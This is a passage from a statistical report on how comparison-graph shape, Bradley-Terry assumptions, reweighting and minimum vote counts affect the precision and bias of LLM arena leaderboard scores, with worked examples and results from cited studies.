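| Chain | 49 | 5,000 | 4.9 | 34 |
| Two groups with one link | 601 | 408 | 4.9 | 19 |

Each step in the chain adds the same amount to the variance. The models at the two ends are 49 steps apart, so their comparison has seven times the standard error of a comparison between neighbours. It is only as precise as about 100 direct votes would make it, even though the arena has collected 245,000 votes in total. In the star, no two models are more than two steps apart.

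In the design with two groups, every comparison between the groups depends on the one link. If that link had only 20 votes, these comparisons would have a standard error of at least 78 points, no matter how many votes the groups had collected internally. The shortcut based on votes per model would underestimate this error at 5 points, because each model has almost 10,000 votes.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated how the worst-case total squared error of the scores depends on the shape of the comparison graph. For K models and N votes, this error is of order K²/N in dense graphs and stars. It lies between K³/N and K⁴/N in chains, rings and pairs of groups joined by a single link. In their simulations, dense graphs and stars had the smallest errors, while chains and linked pairs of groups had the largest.

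Shah and colleagues also recommend expanders when votes are limited. In an expander, each model meets only a few opponents, but many pairs connect any large group of models to the rest. With 50 models and six opponents each, an expander has only 150 pairs to cover, compared with 1,225 in the dense design, and its error grows at the same rate as the dense design's.

A star compares few pairs of models, but its precision depends on the reference model. If that model lost 90% of its votes against every other model, the largest standard error in the star would rise from 6.9 to about 12 points. The star also depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose instead that the better of two models always won 60% of the votes, however far apart they were. A and B could then both win 60% against the reference model, and no number of such votes would show which was better. *Worst-case vs Average-case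 Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves the general result that a connected graph is enough under Bradley-Terry, but not under weaker statistical models that assume only a consistent order.

When an arena keeps adding and retiring models, they form a chain of groups, which allows far more precise comparisons than a chain of single models. For example, an arena might have ten generations of 25 equally strong models, with each generation meeting only the ones just before and after it, and 100 votes per pair. A model from the first generation and one from the tenth would be nine steps apart, but their comparison would have a standard error of only 10.5 points. The standard error would still be about 9.8 points if the generations in between were measured perfectly, because that much comes from the two models' own votes. The intermediate steps add little because 625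 pairs of models link each generation to the next. The calculation ignores any change in voters or prompts between generations.

Effective resistance also does not account for a bias that appears when each pair has few votes. Han and colleagues analyse a design in which every other model is compared only with two reference models. In their example, the reference models are 241 points apart and the others are midway between them. With 400 models and 40 votes per pair, the estimated gap between the reference models has a standard error of about 4 points and is about 3 points too wide on average. Adding models reduces the standard error but not the bias, which shrinks only with more votes per pair.

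### Ford's condition for finite scores

Before asking how precise the scores are, an analyst has to know that the votes determine them. Ford's 1957 condition is that, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Once the anchor is fixed, the votes determine a single set of finite scores if and only if this condition holds. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the condition using arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of every vote. The condition holds if one can follow the arrows from any model to any other.

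Without votes between two groups of models, all of one group's scores can be raised or lowered together without changing the fit. If one group has won every vote against the other, the estimated gap between them is infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes this as estimated win probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If ties don't occur, a model with a true win rate of 90% has a 4% chance of winning all of its first 30 votes, which would make its score infinite.

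Ties make this much less likely on Arena. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a single tie between the two groups is enough to prevent it. When a fifth of votes are ties, a perfect record rarely lasts beyond a few dozen votes, and having no votes at all between groups is the greater concern.

An operator can plan a connected graph but can't control who wins. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition can be checked only once the results are in. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a conservative guarantee in advance, based on every linked pair having at least one win each way. For 50 models spanning 400 points, its bound requires 114 votes on each linked pair for a 95% chance of success. Ford's condition usually needs far fewer votes, since most pairs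 can be one-sided as long as a chain of wins leads from every model to every other.

Racing data illustrate the condition and show that finite scores can still be very imprecise. In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) ranked the drivers of the 2002 NASCAR season, treating each race as a set of pairwise results. They first removed four drivers who had come last in every race they entered and so had no wins. Their basic method then ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had entered only one race.

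### How a penalty hides missing information

Many analysts add a small penalty for scores far from zero, usually a constant λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. Some standard software does this by default. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that such a penalty guarantees a single solution whatever the votes. It can stabilize the scores of models with few votes, but it also produces ordinary-looking scores where the votes can't determine them.

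If A has beaten B in all ten of their votes and neither has met any other model, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the estimated gap depends on the analyst's choice of λ. It is about 370 points with λ = 1, 680 with λ = 0.1, and over 1,000 with λ = 0.01.

The effect is harder to spot when groups are disconnected. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and C wins 60 of 100 against D, with no votes between the two pairs. A tiny penalty centres each pair on 1000 points, so A and C both get 1035 and B and D both get 965. In the table, A is level with C and 70 points above D, but no vote supports either result, and C and D could both be at least 200 points better than A.

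The usual error bars would not show the problem. Arenas often estimate uncertainty by refitting the scores to random resamples of the votes. Each refit would again centre both pairs on 1000, so the difference between A and C would have a 95% margin of about 49 points even though its true uncertainty is unlimited. An analyst should therefore test Ford's condition before fitting, which a computer can do quickly even for hundreds of models.

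### A simulation of dense and disconnected graphs

Singh and colleagues simulated how missing links can distort a ranking. They gave seven models, A to G, true ratings of 1450, 1390, 1250, 1200, 1101, 1150 and 1000, and drew 2,000 battles without ties under each of two designs. They fitted the scores with Arena's published code.

In the dense design, every model met every other, though not equally often, and the fitted ranking matched the true one. This match is expected in theory, because 2,000 votes spread evenly over seven similar models give a standard error of about 19 points, and the closest models were 49 points apart. The actual standard error would be somewhat higher because the models' ratings span 450 points.

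In the second design, each model could battle only some of the others. A won 266 of its 437 battles against B, for example. The ranking put D, E, F and G in the wrong places.

Singh and colleagues describe this design as both sparse and disconnected, but these faults need different remedies. More votes on the existing pairs improve the ranking only if the graph is connected. If it is disconnected, the operator has to add votes between the groups. The size of the error suggests that few or no votes linked the groups, since G's true rating was 101 points below the next lowest model's. The simulation used only one vote history for each design, so it shows that such an error can happen but not how often.

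Singh and colleagues warn that retiring models could disconnect Arena's graph, but they do not report that this has happened. The graph is unlikely to split completely as long as new models are compared with ones already online. In the September 2024 data, the typical model had been compared with 54 others. A more realistic worry is that distant generations of models are only weakly connected.

### What the theorems guarantee

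Simons and Yao showed in 1999 that if every pair of models meets, the error in every score shrinks towards zero as the number of models, K, grows. This takes a total number of votes that grows with K². A fixed number of votes per pair is enough, because each new model gives all the others another opponent.

Later results need far fewer votes if the pairs are chosen at random. Fang and colleagues trace this work from a 2020 paper by Han and co-authors, which lowered the requirement to the order of K (log K)³, to later papers that reached K log K. Random designs cannot do better than K log K, because with fewer pairs some models are likely to have no votes. Negahban and colleagues came close to this limit with Rank Centrality, which runs a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners and scores each model by how often the walk visits it.

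When the number of models K grows from 50 to 400, K log K grows by a factor of 12, as did Arena's vote total between January 2024 and May 2025. By this standard, the votes kept pace with the number of models, even though votes per pair fell sharply.

Other theorems describe the effect of the graph's shape. Negahban and colleagues measure it by the spectral gap, which is close to 1 for a dense graph and close to 0 for one with a bottleneck. In their bound, the number of votes needed grows with 1 divided by the square of the gap. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that bounds based on the spectral gap can be far too pessimistic. For a chain of K models with a fixed number of votes per link, the spectral gap gives an error bound that grows with K², while their bound, based on resistance, grows with √K. For 50 models,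 K² is 2,500 and √K is about 7. They also prove that, once each link has many votes, no method can do much better than their bound. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) likewise concludes that spectral gaps do not give the correct error rates.

Han and colleagues combine the two measures, using resistance for the main error and the spectral gap for the rest. They also show that the errors still shrink when some pairs meet far more often than others, as long as every pair's chance of meeting is comfortably above (log K)²/K. Arena does not satisfy this version of the condition, because models from different years have no chance of meeting.

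Finding only the top few models is a different problem, which Chen and Suh studied in 2015. The number of votes needed grows with K log K divided by the square of the score gap between the last model in the top group and the first one outside it. Halving that gap quadruples the votes needed, just as it does for a single pair. Finding the top ten therefore takes far more votes when the tenth and eleventh models are nearly equal than when there is a clear gap between them.

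These theorems assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that votes are independent and, in most cases, that the range of scores is limited. They also assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on how strong the models are. Fang and colleagues caution that it may do so in real data, as it does when a site shows its best models more often or chooses pairs based on earlier votes.

Most of the theorems give a rate of growth multiplied by an unspecified constant, so an operator can't use them to work out whether 50 models need 10,000 votes or 10 million. Negahban and colleagues do give constants, but the resulting vote counts are too large to be usable. For 50 models with equal votes on every pair, their general theorem requires at least 21 × b⁵ votes per pair, where b is the odds that the strongest model beats the weakest. If the models span 400 points, b is 10 and the requirement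 is about 2.1 million votes per pair, or 2.6 billion in total. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that, with 92% probability, the overall relative error in the models' strengths is at most 50%.

For the same 50 models with just 200 votes per pair, the effective-resistance formula gives a standard error below 9 points for every comparison. This figure is an approximation, not a guarantee, but an operator can calculate it before voting starts from the planned number of votes per pair and a rough guess at the win rates.

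## What uneven sampling does when one score per model does not fit

If a single score per model does not describe how people vote, the scores also depend on which pairs the site shows most often. Collecting more votes in the same proportions does not remove this dependence.

### A cycle among three models

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of their votes, B beats model C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. A cycle like this can arise even if every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes.

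No three scores can reproduce a cycle, since A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the closest possible scores, which depend on how many votes each pair has. The table gives the fitted Arena points for four ways of spreading 2,100 votes when every pair's votes split exactly 60 to 40.

| Votes on A–B | Votes on B–C | Votes on C–A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
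| 700 | 700 | 700 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1053 | 1000 | 947 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 947 | 1053 | 1000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1000 | 947 | 1053 |

When every pair gets the same number of votes, each model wins half of its votes and all three tie. The voters have the same preferences in the other rows, but a different model comes first in each. In the second row, A is 105 points above C, which implies it should win 65% of the votes between them, but it wins 40%.

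The error bars do not reflect this problem. The usual standard error for the gap between A and C in the second row is about 14 points. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, it would be less than 5 points, but the gap would still be 105. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, different sampling policies can produce different rankings even with unlimited votes.

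### How well one score fits Arena's votes

Bakshi and colleagues tested the single-score assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They suspected it would fail for closely related models. Two versions of one model give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. The better version may then win more consistently than its overall lead suggests.

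To measure this, they multiplied the predicted score gap by a factor that could differ for each kind of relationship between models and was set to 1 for unrelated models. They dropped ties and kept the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
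| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 on the score gap raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The gap is about 105 Arena points based on the direct votes and about 73 based on the indirect ones. That difference is far too large to be chance.

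The size of the effect depends partly on how the analyst treats ties. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of their votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The largest multiplier is based on only 17 pairs of versions. Votes from 2025 on newer models gave similar but less precise results.

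A second check tested whether other votes can replace missing ones. For each pair with at least three opponents in common, the researchers compared the direct result with the result implied by those opponents, using separate votes for each. Among unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for every 1.00 predicted from the indirect results, so the indirect evidence was almost exactly right on average. The rise was 1.28 for versions of the same model, 1.23 for sizes of the same model, and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

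Correcting for these relationships hardly changes the leaderboard. Models moved by 2.2 points on average and none by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the scores.

The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, estimating the win rate between related models from votes against other opponents left a bias of about 2.5 percentage points, however many votes there were. About 260 direct votes between the two models brought the typical error to 3 points. By the standard-error formula, direct votes alone are more accurate than the indirect estimate only above about 380 votes.

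### Cycles in the recorded votes

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues looked for cycles by drawing an arrow between every two models to show which had won more of the votes between them. They found many groups of models connected by cycles in both the 140K release and Preference Proxy Evaluations. In a third dataset, UltraFeedback (63,000 comparisons of 17 models), the order was nearly linear.

Many of the cycles in the Arena data could be due to chance. If three models are equally strong and each pair has an odd number of votes, the majority winners form a cycle a quarter of the time. The 46 models ranked from the 140K release form 15,180 groups of three, so many cycles would appear among closely matched models even if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly. Preference Proxy Evaluations tested all 45 pairs of ten models and could not distinguish 23 of the pairs from an even split.

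Showing that a cycle is real takes more votes than most pairs have. If each true win rate is 60%, each pair needs about 280 decisive votes for an 80% chance that all three intervals exclude 50%. Searching thousands of groups for a cycle takes even more votes per pair, because the intervals must be corrected for multiple tests.

Even if the cycles are real, they only slightly reduce how well the ranking agrees with the votes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues scored each ranking by the average share of a pair's votes that agreed with it. In the 140K release, the Bradley-Terry order scored 62.6%. Choosing the majority winner of every pair would score 63.7%, though there may be no single ranking that does this. Some of the 1.1-percentage-point difference comes from pairs whose majority winner was decided by luck, so the effect of real cycles is probably smaller.

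Bakshi and colleagues fitted a more flexible model that can represent cycles. It was only slightly better than Bradley-Terry at predicting votes left out of the fitting, and it was worse than Bradley-Terry on model pairs left out entirely. Arena's votes therefore do not fit one score per model exactly, but there is little evidence of cycles as strong as the one in the worked example.

An arena can run a similar check on its own data. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a test that sets some comparisons aside and predicts them twice, once from the fitted scores and once from each pair's own win rate. If the scores predict worse, the single-score assumption may be wrong. With few votes per pair, the test is more likely to miss a wrong assumption, because the pairs' own win rates are then too noisy to predict well.

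### How reweighting works

Reweighting aims to remove the influence of the sampling policy. Chiang and colleagues fit the scores by minimizing

sum over all votes of (1 / P(pair)) × loss

where P(pair) is the chance that the site would show that pair. The loss is −log of the probability that the scores gave to the actual result, so it is large when the scores make that result unlikely. Without the factor 1 / P(pair), this is ordinary maximum likelihood.

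In the second row of the first table, the site shows A–B and B–C ten times as often as C–A. The weights cancel that difference:

| Pair | Votes | Chance of being shown | Weight per vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1,000 | 47.6% | 2.1 | 2,100 |
| B–C | 1,000 | 47.6% | 2.1 | 2,100 |
| C–A | 100 | 4.8% | 21 | 2,100 |

After weighting, A has 1,260 wins against B and 840 against C. These 2,100 wins are half of its total weight of 4,200. B and C also win half of their total weight, so the fit returns the three-way tie.

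The calculation estimates the scores that would fit best if every pair had the same number of votes. When all pairs have votes, those scores rank the models by their average win rate against all the others. If one score per model fits perfectly, they are also the true scores; otherwise, they are a compromise that no longer depends on how often the site shows each pair.

LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind its leaderboards, has a reweighting feature intended to treat models with fewer battles fairly. LMArena listed the feature among the upgrades of the preceding few months, which suggests that its older public code lacked it, although Chiang and colleagues had described the formula in 2024. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, applies the same inverse weights to Arena's win counts.

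### What reweighting costs

After reweighting, a rarely shown pair counts as much as any other, but its win rate is much less certain. If A, B and C were equally strong, the 2,100 votes in the example would give the gap between A and C a standard error of 14 points without reweighting and 24 points with it. The site would need almost three times as many votes to bring the standard error back down to 14 points with reweighting.

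If the models are equally strong, the average comparison after reweighting is as precise as it would be if every pair had the harmonic mean of the actual vote counts. This is the number of pairs divided by the sum of 1/n over all pairs, where n is a pair's vote count. In the example, it is 3 / (1/1,000 + 1/1,000 + 1/100) = 250, so the 2,100 votes give the same average precision as 750 spread evenly. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest counts, so another 1,000 votes on A–B would raise it only from 250 to about 261, while another 100 on C–A would raise it to about 429.

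The sampling weights that Arena used in May 2025 would have made this loss substantial. If the 60 online models in the earlier example were equally strong, the votes would be worth about 74% as many evenly spread votes without reweighting and about 54% as many with it.

Reweighting can also make single votes very influential. Suppose a model has 54 opponents and about 400 votes against most of them, as was typical in September 2024, but only four votes against one. Each of those four votes would carry 100 times the weight of a vote on an average pair. Changing one of them from a loss to a win would raise the model's score by about 3 points, compared with about 0.03 points without reweighting.

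An analyst can limit this by capping the weights, but rare pairs then count for less than they should under the target, and the sampling policy again has some influence on the scores. Whether to reweight at all depends on how badly one score per model fits. In the cycle, reweighting removes a false gap of 105 points but increases the standard error. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, there would be no false gap, and unweighted scores would be more precise.

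### Whether Arena's scores are unbiased

With many votes, reweighting makes Arena's scores approximately unbiased if every pair has a chance of being shown, the weights match the actual chances, and voters and prompts do not change. Arena's claim in its current policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set" is therefore too strong. "Unbiased" must also mean close to the equal-pair target, because when models beat each other in a cycle, there are no true scores to recover.

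Weighting the votes cannot correct the ranking for a pair of models that has no votes. If the site never showed A and C together in the cycle, the fit would put A 70 points above B and B 70 points above C. A would then lead C by 140 points, although C would beat A 60% of the time. The scores would still be finite and look normal, because the comparison graph would still be connected.

Chiang and colleagues state this condition for their win-rate estimates, requiring the chance of showing each pair to stay above some fixed positive number. Arena's full list of models does not satisfy it, because models from different years were never online together. Arena's current rules also prevent two unreleased models from meeting, since every battle must include a public one. Reweighting can therefore equalize only the pairs that did meet, and release and retirement dates still determine which pairs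 those are.

In a related result, Sargent and colleagues prove that a site choosing pairs based on earlier votes must keep showing some pairs at random, unless it has an AI judge that predicts the human votes perfectly.

Chiang and colleagues' formula for the scores uses a fixed probability of showing each pair, but on a real site these probabilities change whenever a model arrives or leaves. Suppose that traffic is constant, and that A and B are online together for twelve months but A and C for only one. If each vote is weighted by the inverse of its pair's probability at the time of the vote, a pair's total weight is roughly the number of votes on the whole site while both models were online, so A–B counts about twelve times as much as A–C. If the weight is instead the inverse of the pair's share of all votes ever recorded, both pairs count equally.

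The two methods can give different scores when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. In its announcement of Arena-Rank, LMArena does not specify which method it uses. The example there loads only the two models' names and the winner of each vote. An analyst could calculate only the second kind of weight from those columns.

Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when the mix of prompts changes after a model retires. They used four models, A to D, and 2,000 battles on two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on one task, and the rest moved gradually towards the other. The models' strengths differed between tasks. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first and 20% on the second.

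When all four models stayed to the end, the scores reflected both tasks. When D was retired halfway through, the ranking changed completely, with A and D scored too low and B and C too high. A fell in the ranking even though it stayed throughout, because its score depended partly on D's.

Giving each pair equal weight would not solve this. If D's votes came only from the first task, B would appear to beat D 90% of the time, a lead of 382 points. Over an even mix of both tasks, B would win 55% of the time, a lead of 35 points. Giving the B–D pair more weight would only strengthen the outdated result. A correction would need weights for each kind of prompt and some votes on D for the second task. The simulation uses extreme win rates, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the error on Arena.

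Arena's prompts change over time. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began in March 2026 to turn 10% of its direct-chat sessions, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. On 12 May, it began counting votes from these battles. They come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following, and they include no ties.

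In the new votes, Arena found that visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to adjust for each bias, but models that retired before March 2026 still have no votes on the new mix of prompts.

Weighting every pair equally removes the effect of how often the site shows each pair, but the scores still depend on which models are on the list. Suppose the developer of C adds an exact copy of it to the cycle, and the site collects the same number of votes on all six pairs. B now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A has two that it usually loses to. The three-way tie becomes B at 1017 points, both copies of C at 1000, and A at 983, although no voter has changed any preference. If one score per model fitted perfectly, adding the copy would make no difference.

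### Scores that do not assume Bradley-Terry

Reweighting changes how much each vote counts but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* does not assume that the formula is correct. The analyst first decides what the score should mean, such as a model's average win rate against all the others. A machine-learning model then predicts the result for each pair on each prompt, including pairs that the site did not show for that prompt, and the analyst calculates scores from the predictions.

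Since the predictions may be wrong, the method corrects them with the actual votes. It takes the difference between each vote and its prediction, divides it by the chance that the site would show that pair for that prompt, and scales it by the pair's influence on the score. Because only the prediction errors are divided by these chances, a rarely shown pair adds less noise than under ordinary reweighting if the predictions are good. The chances can differ by prompt, so the method can also adjust for a changing mix of recorded prompt types, as long as every pair had some chance of appearing with each type.

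In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the corrected 95% intervals for average win rates contained the true values 94% of the time, compared with 17% for intervals based on the predictions alone. For a Bradley-Terry-type score, the figures were 90% and 9%. A version of the method that assumed voters follow the Bradley-Terry model was the most accurate when the simulated voters did so exactly, but the version without that assumption did better when they did not.

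The researchers also applied the method to the 2023 Arena release, using three definitions of the score. All three gave rankings close to Arena's original one, but they differed in some positions. The Bradley-Terry-type score gave the ranking furthest from the original. There was no true ranking to compare them with, so this does not establish which definition is best.

Rare pairs remain a problem because dividing by a very small chance makes the correction unstable. For a pair with no chance of being shown, the analyst has only the prediction and no votes to correct it. The method also assumes that, among prompts with the same recorded features, whether a vote is missing is unrelated to which answer the person would have preferred. If visitors tend to leave without voting when a particular model answers badly, that model's win rate will be too high, and weights based on the site's sampling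 chances cannot correct it.

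## Minimum vote counts in use

Arenas and researchers often set a minimum vote count and leave out models or pairs that fall below it, or mark them as provisional. Arenas apply the minimum to each model because they publish one score per model, while researchers who study win rates apply it to each pair. A model with 1,000 votes spread evenly over 100 opponents has only 10 votes per pair, so it can meet Arena's current minimum while its pairs fall below almost any per-pair minimum.

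If a model's opponents are as strong as it is and their scores are known exactly, n votes give its score a 95% margin of error of 681/√n Arena points. The margin is about 22 points at 1,000 votes and 12 at 3,000. *CoArena* derives the same formula for two agents compared only with each other.

### Arena's rule for listing a model

In May 2025, LMArena tested each public model until it had 3,000 votes or until its confidence interval was narrow enough to separate it from its neighbours in the ranking, whichever came first. If its neighbours' scores were known exactly, a model 50 points from the nearest ones could have appeared in the ranking after about 190 votes. A model 10 points away would have needed about 4,600 votes, so it would have reached the 3,000-vote limit first.

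Under a second rule, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, LMArena marked the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes from after the release. New votes help because the top scorer among many variants has usually been lucky. If a developer tested eleven equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and released the top scorer, its score would be about 17 points too high on average. Adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,000 would reduce this error to about 6 points, and using only the new votes would remove it.

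In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" mark for every model it had first tested anonymously. The mark stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena doesn't give a number. Arena had dropped the 3,000-vote rule by 30 April 2026, the date of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. It now waits until a model's rating "stabilizes", which takes "at least 1,000; typically more" votes. The policy in force in October 2026 has the same wording, and the same minimum applies before Arena shares an unreleased model's result with its developer.

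Because the old rule had no fixed minimum and the new one has no upper limit, the change from 3,000 to 1,000 does not simply loosen the standard. But outsiders can no longer check whether Arena has followed its rule, because Arena does not define what counts as a stable rating or how many fresh votes are enough.

Arena sometimes discards early votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the code, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The new scores rested on at most twelve days of votes, although the model had been on all four leaderboards since June. Arena's changelog does not give a reason or the number of votes.

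Neither the policy nor the changelog up to 26 October 2026 sets a separate minimum for category leaderboards. The lack of a minimum matters most for small categories such as Arena Expert, which Arena introduced in November 2025 for the hardest prompts and which covers about 5.5% of all prompts. A model with 1,000 votes overall would have about 55 in this category, giving a margin of error of 92 points. It would need about 18,000 votes overall to reach 1,000 in the category.

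### Minimums in other arenas

Smaller arenas accept far fewer votes. TTS Arena, a leaderboard for text-to-speech models, lists a model after 100 votes and marks it "preliminary" until it has 300 (*Ranking*). The site also sorts models by the lower end of their confidence intervals. By the formula above, this places a model with 100 votes about 68 points below its estimated score and a model with 3,000 votes about 12 points below, so the newer model's estimated score must be about 56 points higher for it to rank above the other. This prevents a few lucky wins from putting a model on top, but it also holds back new models that really are better.

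*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena where researchers judge answers to questions about scientific literature. The arena's leaderboard includes only models with at least 100 votes. In January 2026 it listed 38 of the platform's 47 models, with 128 to 2,112 votes each.

The same table breaks each score down into four disciplines. The model with 128 votes, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, scores 844 in natural science and 1039 in engineering. If its votes are spread evenly, it has 32 per discipline, and each score has a margin of error of about 120 points. Chance alone could produce the 195-point difference, so a minimum of 100 votes overall does little to make the discipline scores reliable.

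*CoArena* has the lowest minimum, 30 battles. Unlike the others, it is meant to keep out perfect records, whose fitted ratings would depend on the penalty. Until an agent reaches 30 battles, the site withholds its fitted rating and shows a running estimate with an interval as wide as the whole scale. Thirty battles make a perfect record unlikely for most agents but still leave a margin of about 124 points.

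Alibaba's AI Arena, which compares image generators, has far more votes per model. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives at least 10,000 comparisons for each, though not as a minimum for listing. Alibaba's Qwen-Image trails the leader by 30 points and is more than 30 ahead of some competitors. With 10,000 votes per model, the margin of error on a lead is only about 10 points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider because the votes share about 5,000 prompts.

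The table compares these numbers. Its last column applies to two models with the same number of votes, whose combined uncertainty is √2 times that of a single score.

| Votes on a model | Where the number applies | Margin on its score (points) | Margin on its lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | *CoArena*, fitted rating appears | 124 | 176 |
| 100 | TTS Arena and *SciArena*, model appears | 68 | 96 |
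| 300 | TTS Arena, "preliminary" mark removed | 39 | 56 |
| 1,000 | Arena since 2026, minimum for listing | 22 | 30 |
| 3,000 | LMArena in May 2025, limit on the wait | 12 | 18 |
| 10,000 | AI Arena, reported number | 7 | 10 |

Some arenas publish ratings without a minimum vote count. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, runs an arena where visitors pick the sloppier of two texts. Its 18 models have 142 to 181 votes each, and the paper treats the results as exploratory. More votes would not help much, because the arena uses Elo ratings with a K-factor of 32, which lets one vote move a score by up to 32 points. Even against evenly matched opponents with known scores, such a rating has a standard error of about 53 points no matter how many votes it receives. A minimum vote count is useful only if the scoring method becomes more precise as votes accumulate.

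*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added votes where they were most needed instead of excluding models. Ten AI agents each trained a language model, and people compared the results with one another and with NVIDIA's own version. The second round of ratings used 1,096 votes on 11 models, or about 200 per model, since each vote compares two models. After the arena closed, the researchers ran extra battles among three of the leading models. NVIDIA's version won 39 of its 65 battles against the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and lost 18. Those votes are enough to show a lead for this pair, but the two models were about level after the researchers adjusted for answer length and formatting.

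### What counts towards the minimum

Two arenas with the same minimum may count votes differently. Arena's filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of all submitted votes in July 2025. In August, Arena changed the vote totals on its leaderboard to include battles against models no longer listed there. The totals rose, but the scores stayed the same because their calculation already included those battles.

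A minimum should count only the votes that enter the scores, which can be far fewer than the votes collected. The first round of *RSI Arena* collected 1,685 votes in ordinary battles, but only 795 counted toward the ratings after checks on voters and the removal of battles with web search. *SlopBench* could not reconcile its totals. Its 1,587 accepted votes should give 3,174 appearances by models, but the counts for its 18 models add up to 2,914.

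### Minimums for pairs in research

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues applied two filters to Arena's 140K release. For tests of single pairs, they kept only pairs with at least 200 votes. For full rankings, they linked any two models with at least one vote between them and looked for the largest clique, meaning the largest group in which every model has met every other. This left 46 of the 53 models. They can't have required 200 votes per pair here too, because 46 models form 1,035 pairs, which would need at least 207,000 votes, and the release has about 136,000.

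The ranking method required a clique because it sorts models by repeatedly comparing two of them, and it may need to compare any pair. A Bradley-Terry fit works even when many pairs have no votes, as long as the votes satisfy Ford's condition.

A clique filter removes many more models from data that covers a longer period. In the September 2024 data from *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 3,455 pairs of the 129 models had votes. A clique of 84 models would need votes on 3,486 pairs, so the filter would drop at least 46 models. It would probably drop many more, since a typical model had been compared with only 54 others.

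Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set no minimum for Preference Proxy Evaluations, where every pair has fewer than 100 votes. Across the methods they compared, the pairwise tests picked the correct winner 85 to 87% of the time on this dataset, compared with 92 to 95% on Arena and 97 to 98% on UltraFeedback, where they included only pairs with at least 200 votes. They attribute the lower accuracy to the small vote counts.

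Small vote counts could explain a difference this large. A model with a true win rate of 55% will be ahead about 81% of the time after 78 votes and about 92% of the time after 200. But the filter may also have left easier pairs, since the clear-cut pairs in Lee's Arena data tended to get more votes. A fairer test would take the pairs with at least 200 votes and repeat the analysis using only 78 votes from each.

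Lee estimates that the tenth of model pairs that are hardest to tell apart need at least 395 votes each for 90% power. The estimate is based on the 34 Arena pairs that had at least 200 decisive votes. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the underlying gap corresponds to a requirement of about 80 to 810 votes per pair.

Lee also checked whether win rates changed as votes accumulated. Among pairs that eventually reached 200 votes, the gap after 50 votes correlated at 0.93 with the final gap, so the filter probably distorts the win rates of the pairs it keeps only a little. The check can't show whether the excluded pairs are similar.

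Other researchers have used lower minimums. Bakshi and colleagues kept pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, and Lee used a minimum of ten for BigCodeArena. With 80% power, a study can detect a win rate of about 60% from 200 votes, about 70% from 50, and only above 90% from ten. A study can average over many pairs with few votes, as Bakshi and colleagues did, but it can't draw conclusions about each pair.

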